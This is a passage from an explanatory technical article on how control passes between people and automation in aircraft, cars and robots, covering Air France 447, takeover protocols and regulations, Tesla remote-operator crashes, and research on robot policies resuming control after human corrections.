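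Stating who has control does not by itself make a transfer safe. The Predator pilot near Nogales knew which console he had put in control, but its lever was in the wrong position.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French investigation authority, the captain was resting when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and his colleague acknowledged it, so both knew who had taken over from the automation. The right-seat copilot then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and stalled.

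About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the left-hand pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, which on this aircraft locks out the other pilot's sidestick. The right-hand pilot took priority back almost immediately without announcing it. About two minutes later, both pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time. The right-hand pilot then told the left-hand pilot to take the controls, less than a minute before impact.

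The A330's two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. When both pilots move their sticks and neither has priority, the flight computers add the two inputs, up to the most that one stick could command. If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, the inputs cancel out. The aircraft has a "dual input" voice warning for this reason.

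Poor communication about control probably did not doom the flight. The aircraft had already stalled and was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute around the time of the first unannounced change of control. The BEA attributed the accident mainly to the loss of reliable airspeeds, inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognize the stall. A proper exchange would have settled who was flying, but that pilot would still have needed to recognize the stall and lower the nose.

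### The exchange as a state machine

Engineers can turn the pilots' procedure into a finite state machine for a person and an automated system. In the version below, the automation starts in control and the operator takes over.

| State | Who has control | What leads to the next state | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Automation | Either side asks for a takeover | No time limit |
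| Readiness check | Automation | Sensors detect the operator, and the operator's controls work and match the last command | The request lapses |
| Acceptance | Automation | The operator does something deliberate, such as squeezing a grip | The automation continues, or stops the machine if it cannot continue safely |
| Transfer | Changes in one step | The software switches from the automation's commands to the operator's | The automation keeps control |
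| Confirmation | Operator | The display shows the change and the operator gives a first command | The machine slows down or stops |

An analyst could check this design with Rushby's method by adding a variable for who the operator believes has control.

The machine's messages should state only what its software can establish. The software can record that a request arrived, whose commands the motors are following and whether any old actions remain in the queue, but it cannot establish that the operator understands the situation. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are on the road, but "driver ready" is only an inference from that. If the automation kept part of the authority after acceptance, "you have control" would be false, and a message such as "you control the arm, automation controls the gripper" would be more accurate.

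### Lost and late messages

A remote operator depends on a radio link that can lose or delay any of these messages. If the operator's acceptance is lost, the automation keeps control, but the operator may believe they have taken it. This does little harm if the operator waits for the confirmation before relying on their controls.

Losing the confirmation is more dangerous. The machine has switched to the operator's commands, but the operator is still waiting and gives none, so nobody is steering. The machine should therefore slow down or stop unless the operator's first command arrives within a set time.

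A late acceptance could also cause the software to hand control to an operator who is no longer watching. This could happen if a request times out, the automation resumes its route, and the operator turns to another robot before the old acceptance arrives. The software can reject the late acceptance if each request has a number and an expiry time.

Adding more confirmations cannot fully remove uncertainty about who has control, because whoever sends the last message does not know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Designers can instead make the machine's onboard software the only authority on who has control and have it report this regularly. MAVLink, an open messaging standard for drones, supports this approach. One ground station can request control from another, the request can expire, and the drone broadcasts which station is in control.

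Each step also takes time. If a message takes 0.3 seconds to travel one way, a request, a reply, an acceptance and a confirmation take 1.2 seconds, plus the time the operator needs to read and respond. In the 1.2 seconds alone, a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 1.2 meters, and a car on a highway at 25 m/s would travel 30 meters.

### When there is no time to confirm

A driver who sees a pedestrian in front of the car cannot let the car travel another 30 meters while confirming who has control. Grabbing the wheel or pressing the brake must take effect immediately, and the confirmation must come afterwards. Similarly, when a student makes a dangerous mistake, flight instructors announce that they have control as they take it.

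The drawback is that people will sometimes take control by accident, as some of the drivers in Gothenburg did with a pedal. A force threshold can filter out many accidental touches with much less delay than a second button press. If the driver has to turn the wheel with a certain force for a tenth of a second, a car at 25 m/s travels 2.5 meters before it responds. A clear signal after the switch matters even more here, because the driver may not have meant to take control.

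Some vehicles have no fixed controls, so a passenger who notices a hazard cannot take over the steering. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA opened an inquiry in September 2026 into how Tesla had certified the vehicle, which had just begun commercial service in Austin.

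### Rules for drones and automated cars

Drone rules focus on who is responsible. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations requires operators of small drones to designate a remote pilot in command before or during the flight. Someone without a certificate may fly under that pilot's direct supervision, but only if the pilot can immediately take direct control. Part 107 does not prescribe any words for transferring control.

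Control of larger remotely piloted aircraft may pass from one station to another during a flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization's 2015 manual on these aircraft advises that only one station should have control at any moment and that the pilots at the two stations should coordinate the handover. Because these pilots can talk to each other, they can use much the same exchange as pilots who share a cockpit.

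UN Regulation 157 covers a person and a machine. It applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, originally at up to 60 km/h and, since an amendment that took effect in 2023, at up to 130 km/h. It follows most of the steps in the table above, with sensors in place of speech:

- The car requests a takeover with a "transition demand", a warning that must become more intense within four seconds.
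- The system switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and appears attentive, judging by the direction of their gaze or head.
- If the driver does not respond, the car begins a maneuver to minimize risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.

The driver never has to state that they have control. The car must display whether the system is on, and this display replaces the spoken confirmation only if the driver looks at it.

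The regulation also provides for emergencies. The driver can override the automated steering by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough, and the thresholds depend partly on whether the driver seems attentive. Braking harder than the system also overrides it. However, the car may reduce or suppress a driver's input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. This sensibly protects against a startled driver swerving into another car, but it means that grabbing the wheel does not always give the driver full control.

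Regulation 157 is written for a driver sitting in the car, so it does not help with remote takeovers. Like other UN vehicle regulations, it also does not apply in the United States.

### What tests show about confirmation steps

Researchers have rarely compared the same takeover with and without a confirmation step. The Gothenburg study comes close to testing a demanding confirmation step, a two-button press that some drivers failed to complete. A step meant to prevent misunderstandings can therefore cause one if it differs from what people do naturally. Regulation 157 avoids this problem by accepting hands on the wheel as confirmation.

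The time limit also has to allow for the slowest people. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A ten-second limit would have been too short for the slowest of them, but in many situations where the automation needs help, there is no time for a much longer one.

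Confirming who has control is much easier when the machine can safely stand still. Hugging Face's robot arms pause before a takeover, so the operator can take as long as they like to confirm, provided that holding the arm still is safe.

### Takeover as a game

An exchange procedure determines how control changes hands, but not when it should. Two papers from August 2026 treat the decision of when to transfer control as an optimization problem. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models takeover as a game in which a human and an automated system both act to minimize total cost.

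At each moment, each player either requests a switch or does nothing. When the human has control, it passes to the automation only if both request the switch. When the automation has control, the human can try to take over alone, which succeeds with probability q. If the automation also requests the switch, the takeover always succeeds.

Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the automation in control, h the human's cost of switching and a the automation's cost of making an offer. Compared with doing nothing, the expected savings are

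override alone: q·D − h

agreed handover: D − h − a

Overriding alone is the best choice only if D is between h/q and a/(1 − q). That range exists only if q is at least h/(h + a). In Banik and Hovakimyan's example, h is 0.35 and a is 0.2, so overriding alone can be the best choice only if it succeeds at least 63.6% of the time.

Suppose q is 80%. If D is 0.8, overriding alone saves 0.29 and an agreed handover saves 0.25. If D rises to 1.5, the agreed handover saves more, 0.95 compared with 0.85, because it cannot fail. In the model, both kinds of takeover are equally fast, but in a real emergency reaching an agreement takes time.

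The published rule for switching also has a gap, because it compares an agreed handover with an override but not with doing nothing. If q is 50% and D is 0.5, the rule selects an agreed handover, which scores 0.05 worse than leaving the automation in control.

In a simulated lane-keeping task, the switching rule reduced the worst-case cost by almost 19% compared with leaving the automation in control throughout, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the human in control.

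The second paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), applies a similar rule to a simulated drone that descends to a target altitude. Here q represents how likely the human is to override. The table shows the average total cost of each strategy.

| Strategy | Total cost | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rule from the model | 40.5 | 56% |
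| Human always in control | 43.2 | 100% |
| Automation always in control | 45.6 | 0% |
| Human takes over whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 41% |

The cost under the model's rule was 6% lower than under constant human control and 11% lower than under constant automation. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results do not support. The last strategy's poor result suggests that switching whenever the error crosses a threshold can be worse than never switching, although Banik and Hovakimyan tested only one threshold.

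The two meanings of q call for different remedies. If overrides fail because the interface is slow, engineers should fix it. If the operator rarely tries to override, an alert may help. Neither paper tested people, and both models assume that the human and the automation always have correct information about which of them has control. The models could help a designer choose when to request a takeover, but they cannot be used to test whether an exchange procedure prevents confusion about who has control.

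### Tesla's remote-operator crashes

Tesla's robotaxis in Texas sometimes pass control to an employee who drives the car remotely. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that by October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote operator was driving.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after climbing a curb | 8 mph |
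| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | About 1 mph |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reported in late November that the count was still five in NHTSA data through September. In four of the cases, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote operator took over. The report on the dumpster crash does not explain why the operator was driving.

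The low speeds are partly due to company policy. Tesla had told lawmakers that it lets remote operators drive only below 10 mph, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026).

In the July 2025 crash, control and information were divided among the car's automation, a safety monitor on board and a remote operator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that the monitor asked for support because the automation would not move the car forward. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the curb into a fence. The version of Tesla's report reproduced in Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026) leaves out the monitor's request.

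An exchange between two parties would not have been enough here, because the monitor also needed to know when the remote operator began to drive, and both needed to know which of them would stop the car if something went wrong. The published accounts do not include what they told each other or whether the monitor tried to intervene. It is also unclear which controls the monitor could reach. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel, but Tesla had launched the service with monitors in the front passenger seat.

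None of the five reports shows that mode confusion occurred, because none describes what the operator believed about the car. Electrek points to other difficulties of remote driving, including connection delays, a limited view and no physical feel for the car. These could explain why someone who knew they had full control still hit a fence. In Houston the stump was hidden, and in Dallas the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the SUV it touched.

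The official data are also ambiguous about who had control. Motorhead found that Tesla marked the automated system "verified engaged" in all five reports but listed a remote operator in the driver field of only three. The "verified engaged" label may be technically correct, since NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. But an investigator who read only that label would think the software had been driving.

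Lambert emphasizes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however safe remote driving was, because companies do not file crash reports about takeovers that go well. Five crashes would be a failure rate of 10% if Tesla's remote operators had taken over 50 times, but 0.01% if they had taken over 50,000 times. Tesla does not disclose the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

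Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, mostly avoids transferring control to remote staff. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey quoted by Electrek, Waymo wrote that its remote staff do not drive the car but give it guidance, which its software can accept or reject. As an exception, staff can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo had used this function only in training. Because the automation normally keeps control, remote staff do not have to take over at the car's current steering angle and speed. They can still give bad advice, and someone may still need to come and move the car.

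## Surprises when control returns to the automation

After an operator has dealt with a problem, control usually returns to automation that has no record of why the operator stepped in. The table shows five ways this return can go wrong.

| Problem at return | Example |
|---|---|
| The automation pursues an old goal | Degani's cruise control went back to a speed he had set more than ten miles earlier |
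| It undoes the person's correction | Someone pushes a robot arm off its path, and the arm goes back to the path |
| It starts in a state it cannot handle | A policy resumes with the arm in a position that never appeared in its training |
| It engages in an unexpected mode | The autopilots at Nagoya started in go-around mode while the crew was trying to land |
| It has not resumed at all | A driver who has braked expects the cruise control to hold the speed, but it is waiting for "resume" |

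### The Predator's lost-link program

Control can also return to the automation without anyone choosing it. If a Predator B lost its radio link, it switched to a lost-link program, a loop of positions and altitudes that it flew by itself until the link came back. If the link never came back, the aircraft eventually ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

After the 2006 crash near Nogales, the NTSB found that this program was complex and that pilots did not know which path the aircraft would take first or what could happen if the program's altitude setting was wrong. One pilot had entered the altitude at the start of the mission, as required, but did not raise it when the aircraft flew on to an area that needed a higher setting. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of the restricted airspace that separated it from other traffic.

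The setting had no effect while the pilot was flying, so nothing drew attention to it. It was a hidden target, like the stored speed in Degani's cruise control example. Air traffic controllers could have been surprised too, because Customs and Border Protection had changed some lost-link routes without telling them.

The program could not save the aircraft near Nogales after the console switch cut off its fuel, because it could not open the fuel valve or restart the engine. The NTSB recommended training pilots in what the aircraft would do after losing its link. It also recommended finding a way to restart the engine while the program was running. Once this aircraft was out of contact, only a way to restart the engine could have helped, since knowing the route would not have restored power.

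### A cup that the robot puts back

A learned policy can undo a correction even if the software deletes its old plan. Suppose a robot is setting a table, and in its training demonstrations the cup always ends up beside the plate. The robot has put the cup there and is about to fetch a hot dish. The operator sees that the dish will not fit, takes over, moves the cup 30 cm to the left and releases control. If the policy has no memory, the following may happen:

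1. The software deletes the old action chunk and takes a new camera image.
2. The image shows a cup away from the plate. In the demonstrations, this is how the table looks before someone moves the cup to the plate.
3. The policy generates a movement toward the cup.
4. The robot puts the cup back beside the plate, and the operator has to intervene again.

Deleting the chunk removed the old movement but not the old goal, which came from the policy's training. A policy trained to fetch dishes but not to arrange cups might have left the cup alone.

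Robots that follow a planned path have a similar problem. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes robots that yield while a person pushes them and return to their original path as soon as the person lets go. It argues that the push is evidence that the robot's objective was wrong, so the robot should revise it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends this idea to several related corrections. But a single correction can have many explanations. The operator with the cup may want it moved only until the dish arrives, or may want every cup farther from its plate.

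### What memory changes

A policy with memory has more information, because its record includes the cup beside the plate and then the move. This helps only if the policy has learned what such a sequence means. If its training included no interventions, it may still treat the cup as out of place.

Memory also helps a robot tell which steps it has finished. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) notes that policies without memory can confuse similar views from different stages of a task. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives a policy the video of its run so far. When the researchers hid one completed pick-and-place from the video, the policy's count fell by one. When they substituted video from another run, the robot went for that run's target. On a physical robot, the policy succeeded in 58.3% and 70.0% of trials on two tasks where the evidence it needed disappeared before the robot acted.

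This dependence on the record could cause errors when control returns to the robot. Suppose a robot has to put three cups into a deep box. It puts in one, then the operator takes over and adds another. If the software leaves the takeover out of the robot's memory, the robot may count only one cup and add two more, for a total of four. Designers therefore have to decide whether the operator's actions count as part of the robot's history. The same question applies to *ActMem-VLA*, where the memory consists of the actions the robot has carried out.

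Giving a policy memory can also introduce errors. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes "copycat behavior", in which a policy trained on past observations learns to repeat its previous actions. If an operator moves a cup to the left and then returns control, such a policy might keep moving it left.

### Returning control in an unfamiliar state

An intervention can leave the robot in a state its training did not cover. Errors then tend to compound, because a poor action leads to a less familiar state, where the next action is likely to be worse.

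Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step and cannot recover. It will spend about five steps off course on average in a 100-step run, and about 19 in a 200-step run. If it always recovered after one step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2. A policy that cannot recover and is already off course when the operator returns control will spend the whole run off course.

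Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, measured how much the starting state matters in a driving simulator. Their policy consisted of several neural networks, and they used disagreement among the networks as a measure of doubt. They set a threshold based on the level of doubt when a human driver had taken over. When the car started above this threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per meter and 20 times as many road departures as when it started below. Some of the high-doubt starts may have been harder for any driver.

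*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies by starting them in the middle of tasks that had begun to go wrong. UnifoLM completed 98.83% of the simulated LIBERO tasks from the normal start but only 48.00% from these states. The best policy, π0.5, completed 64.40% from these states. These figures do not estimate the effect of a typical intervention, because the researchers kept only states from which their reference policies recovered 10–90% of the time.

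Li and colleagues also tested a short correction, in which a second controller, trained on successful recoveries by other policies, ran for 30 steps and then returned control to π0.5. This raised the success rate from 64.4% to 71.2%. Starting π0.5 from 30 steps before the selected state worked slightly better, at 74.0%. A real robot can sometimes retrace its movements, but it cannot reverse effects such as a spilled drink.

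A brief takeover does not always help the automation that resumes control. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes runs in which the AI model GPT-6 Astra could take over from a robot policy up to three times, for at most 900 actions each time. The policy then continued from the new state. The paper reports no gain attributable to these interventions. On one task the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.67 over two runs, but Astra never acted in one of them.

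### Training on interventions

Developers can make these states more familiar to the policy by training it on what operators did in them. In Kelly and colleagues' method, a driver takes over when the car seems unsafe, steers it back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the driver's recovery becomes training data. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions or road departures, while a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and six departures. The researchers cautioned that the test was too small for firm conclusions.

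Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, introduced Sirius, which gives human interventions extra weight in training. It gives less weight to the robot's actions just before an intervention, since the operator presumably saw something wrong with them. They reported that Sirius improved policy success by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over the best earlier methods.

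Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, learns from the robot's own attempts as well as from human corrections. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a second network that estimates how much longer a task will take. The software uses this estimate to label the robot's actions as better or worse than expected, and it labels every human correction as good. The policy learns from both kinds of action and is prompted to produce good ones when it runs.

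For box assembly, the team collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with interventions in each of two rounds. After the second round, the number of boxes the robot successfully completed per hour had doubled. The corrections may not account for all of this improvement, because two rounds without any human corrections increased the hourly rate by 50% when the task was folding T-shirts and shorts.

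Labeling every correction as good is also questionable. In *Q-OIL*, the operator's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections vary in quality and call intervening "a disruptive event".

Ai and colleagues provide stronger evidence for corrections by comparing them with an equal number of extra demonstrations. Across eight tasks, the average success rate rose from 25.6% to 93.9% after four rounds of corrections, but only to 58.3% with 100 more demonstrations. Operators spent 72% less time in control per run in the last round than in the first. In the two simulated tasks, a person chose when to intervene but a planning program made the corrections.

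### Do these studies measure the return itself?

Most of these studies measure whether the trained policy eventually succeeds, rather than what the robot does just after control returns to it. Amin and colleagues report success and completed tasks per hour. Liu and colleagues report success and human workload, and Ai and colleagues also count takeovers and measure their length. Kelly and colleagues' simulator test comes closer because it varied the starting state, but no person handed over control.

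Newer studies often report how much human help a robot needs. *ARMADA* (2025) reduced its human intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. *UniIntervene++* (2026) measures the share of steps under human control. These measures are useful for tracking workload, but they can obscure failures that happen soon after the robot regains control. Two robots that each need a second takeover of the same length get the same score, even if one fails two seconds after regaining control and the other fails after two minutes.

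The recordings could show the difference. Sirius and the system by Ai and colleagues both label the robot's actions just before a takeover, but neither labels the period just after the robot regains control. Researchers could add that label and report how often an operator has to take over again within, say, ten seconds.

Tang and Zhi measured the switch back to automation. Their system, AutoIntervene, keeps running the automated policy in the background while the operator is in control. It returns control to the policy when the camera images resemble successful runs and the policy's proposed actions resemble those that worked in similar scenes. The rule for regaining control is stricter than the rule for keeping it. The thresholds exclude the worst 5% of scores from successful demonstrations when the policy is in control, but the worst 30% when the operator is. This gap helps prevent control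 from switching back and forth repeatedly.

AutoIntervene was tested by moving a box 5 cm while a robot was trying to open its lid. In ten runs, it returned control to the robot every time it should have, after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid, and at no other time. Without the check on proposed actions, it made only 56% of the returns it should have, and only 56% of the returns it made were correct. An earlier method used the same threshold in both directions and often took control away again immediately. The result is promising, but it comes from one task, and a correctly timed return does not guarantee that the robot then does what the operator wants.

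### Drivers and automatic re-engagement

Some cars take control back without a request from the driver. In one condition of the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers took full control of the steering by applying more than 0.2 newton-meters of torque to the wheel. The automation resumed control once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

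This is convenient after a small correction, but light steering does not always mean the driver has finished the maneuver. A driver passing a cyclist may steer out, then hold the wheel almost still while alongside. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 meters in the second before the automation resumes. If the automation has not detected the cyclist, it may steer back toward the middle of the lane.

A sensor fault can cause the same problem in a robot. In Ai and colleagues' system, the software treats the grip as released if its touch sensor disconnects or the sensor's data are more than half a second old. The policy could then resume while the operator is still holding the grip, unless the operator is using another control.

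There is much less research on returns than on takeovers in cars. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) notes that few studies have examined the return. It measured how quickly drivers pressed a button after a message that the automation was ready. Drivers with more preparation responded faster, but only the first time. Drivers had been instructed to press the button as soon as they got the message, so their speed does not show whether they knew what the car would do next.

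In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers instead chose when to return control, which is closer to ordinary driving. After each of nine takeovers, they returned control once they had stabilized the car in the right-hand lane and thought it was safe. A useful follow-up would ask drivers, just before they let go, what mode, speed and lane they expect. This matters especially in cars with two levels of automation, because a driver who had been using Level 3 must keep watching the road if only Level 2 is available when they return control.

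### Ways to make a return safer

No study appears to have compared the main remedies with one another. They address different problems, as the table shows.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show the next action before release | An immediate movement in the wrong direction | A mistake that comes after the preview ends |
| Confirm the goal | An old target that is still in force | Actions that do not follow the stated goal |
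| Restart slowly | Any visible mistake, if the operator can stop it in time | Mistakes by machines that cannot safely slow down |
| Return only from familiar states | A position or scene outside the policy's training | A familiar action that the operator does not want |

In the cup example, a one-second preview might show the arm reaching toward the cup but not putting it back beside the plate. If the policy samples its actions at random, the robot also has to execute the chunk the operator saw instead of sampling a new one. AutoIntervene already computes the next chunk while the operator is in control, so a similar system could display it.

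Confirming the goal would help more. If the robot displayed "next: put the cup beside the plate", the operator could reject that goal before returning control. But the display is only useful if the policy's actions follow the text, which they often do not.

A slow restart leaves the plan unchanged but gives the operator time to notice it. Moving the cup back 30 cm would take one second at 0.3 m/s and six seconds at 0.05 m/s. Ai and colleagues' single-arm robot holds still after release until the policy has a new plan. The pause could make an operator think the robot has not resumed control, so the display should distinguish "waiting for a plan" from "you have control".

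Returning control only in familiar states would probably not save the cup. The demonstrations often show a cup away from the plate, and a successful robot would pick it up, so a system like AutoIntervene might approve the return. The check is more useful after an awkward correction that leaves the arm in a strange position. People usually decide for themselves when to return control. In *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, the operator lets go once the robot is back in a recoverable state. But a position that looks safe to a person may still be rare in the demonstrations.

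When control returns to the automation because the operator has lost contact, it is too late to make any of these checks. A Predator pilot would have to confirm the lost-link route and altitude beforehand, and again whenever the aircraft entered an area that required different settings.
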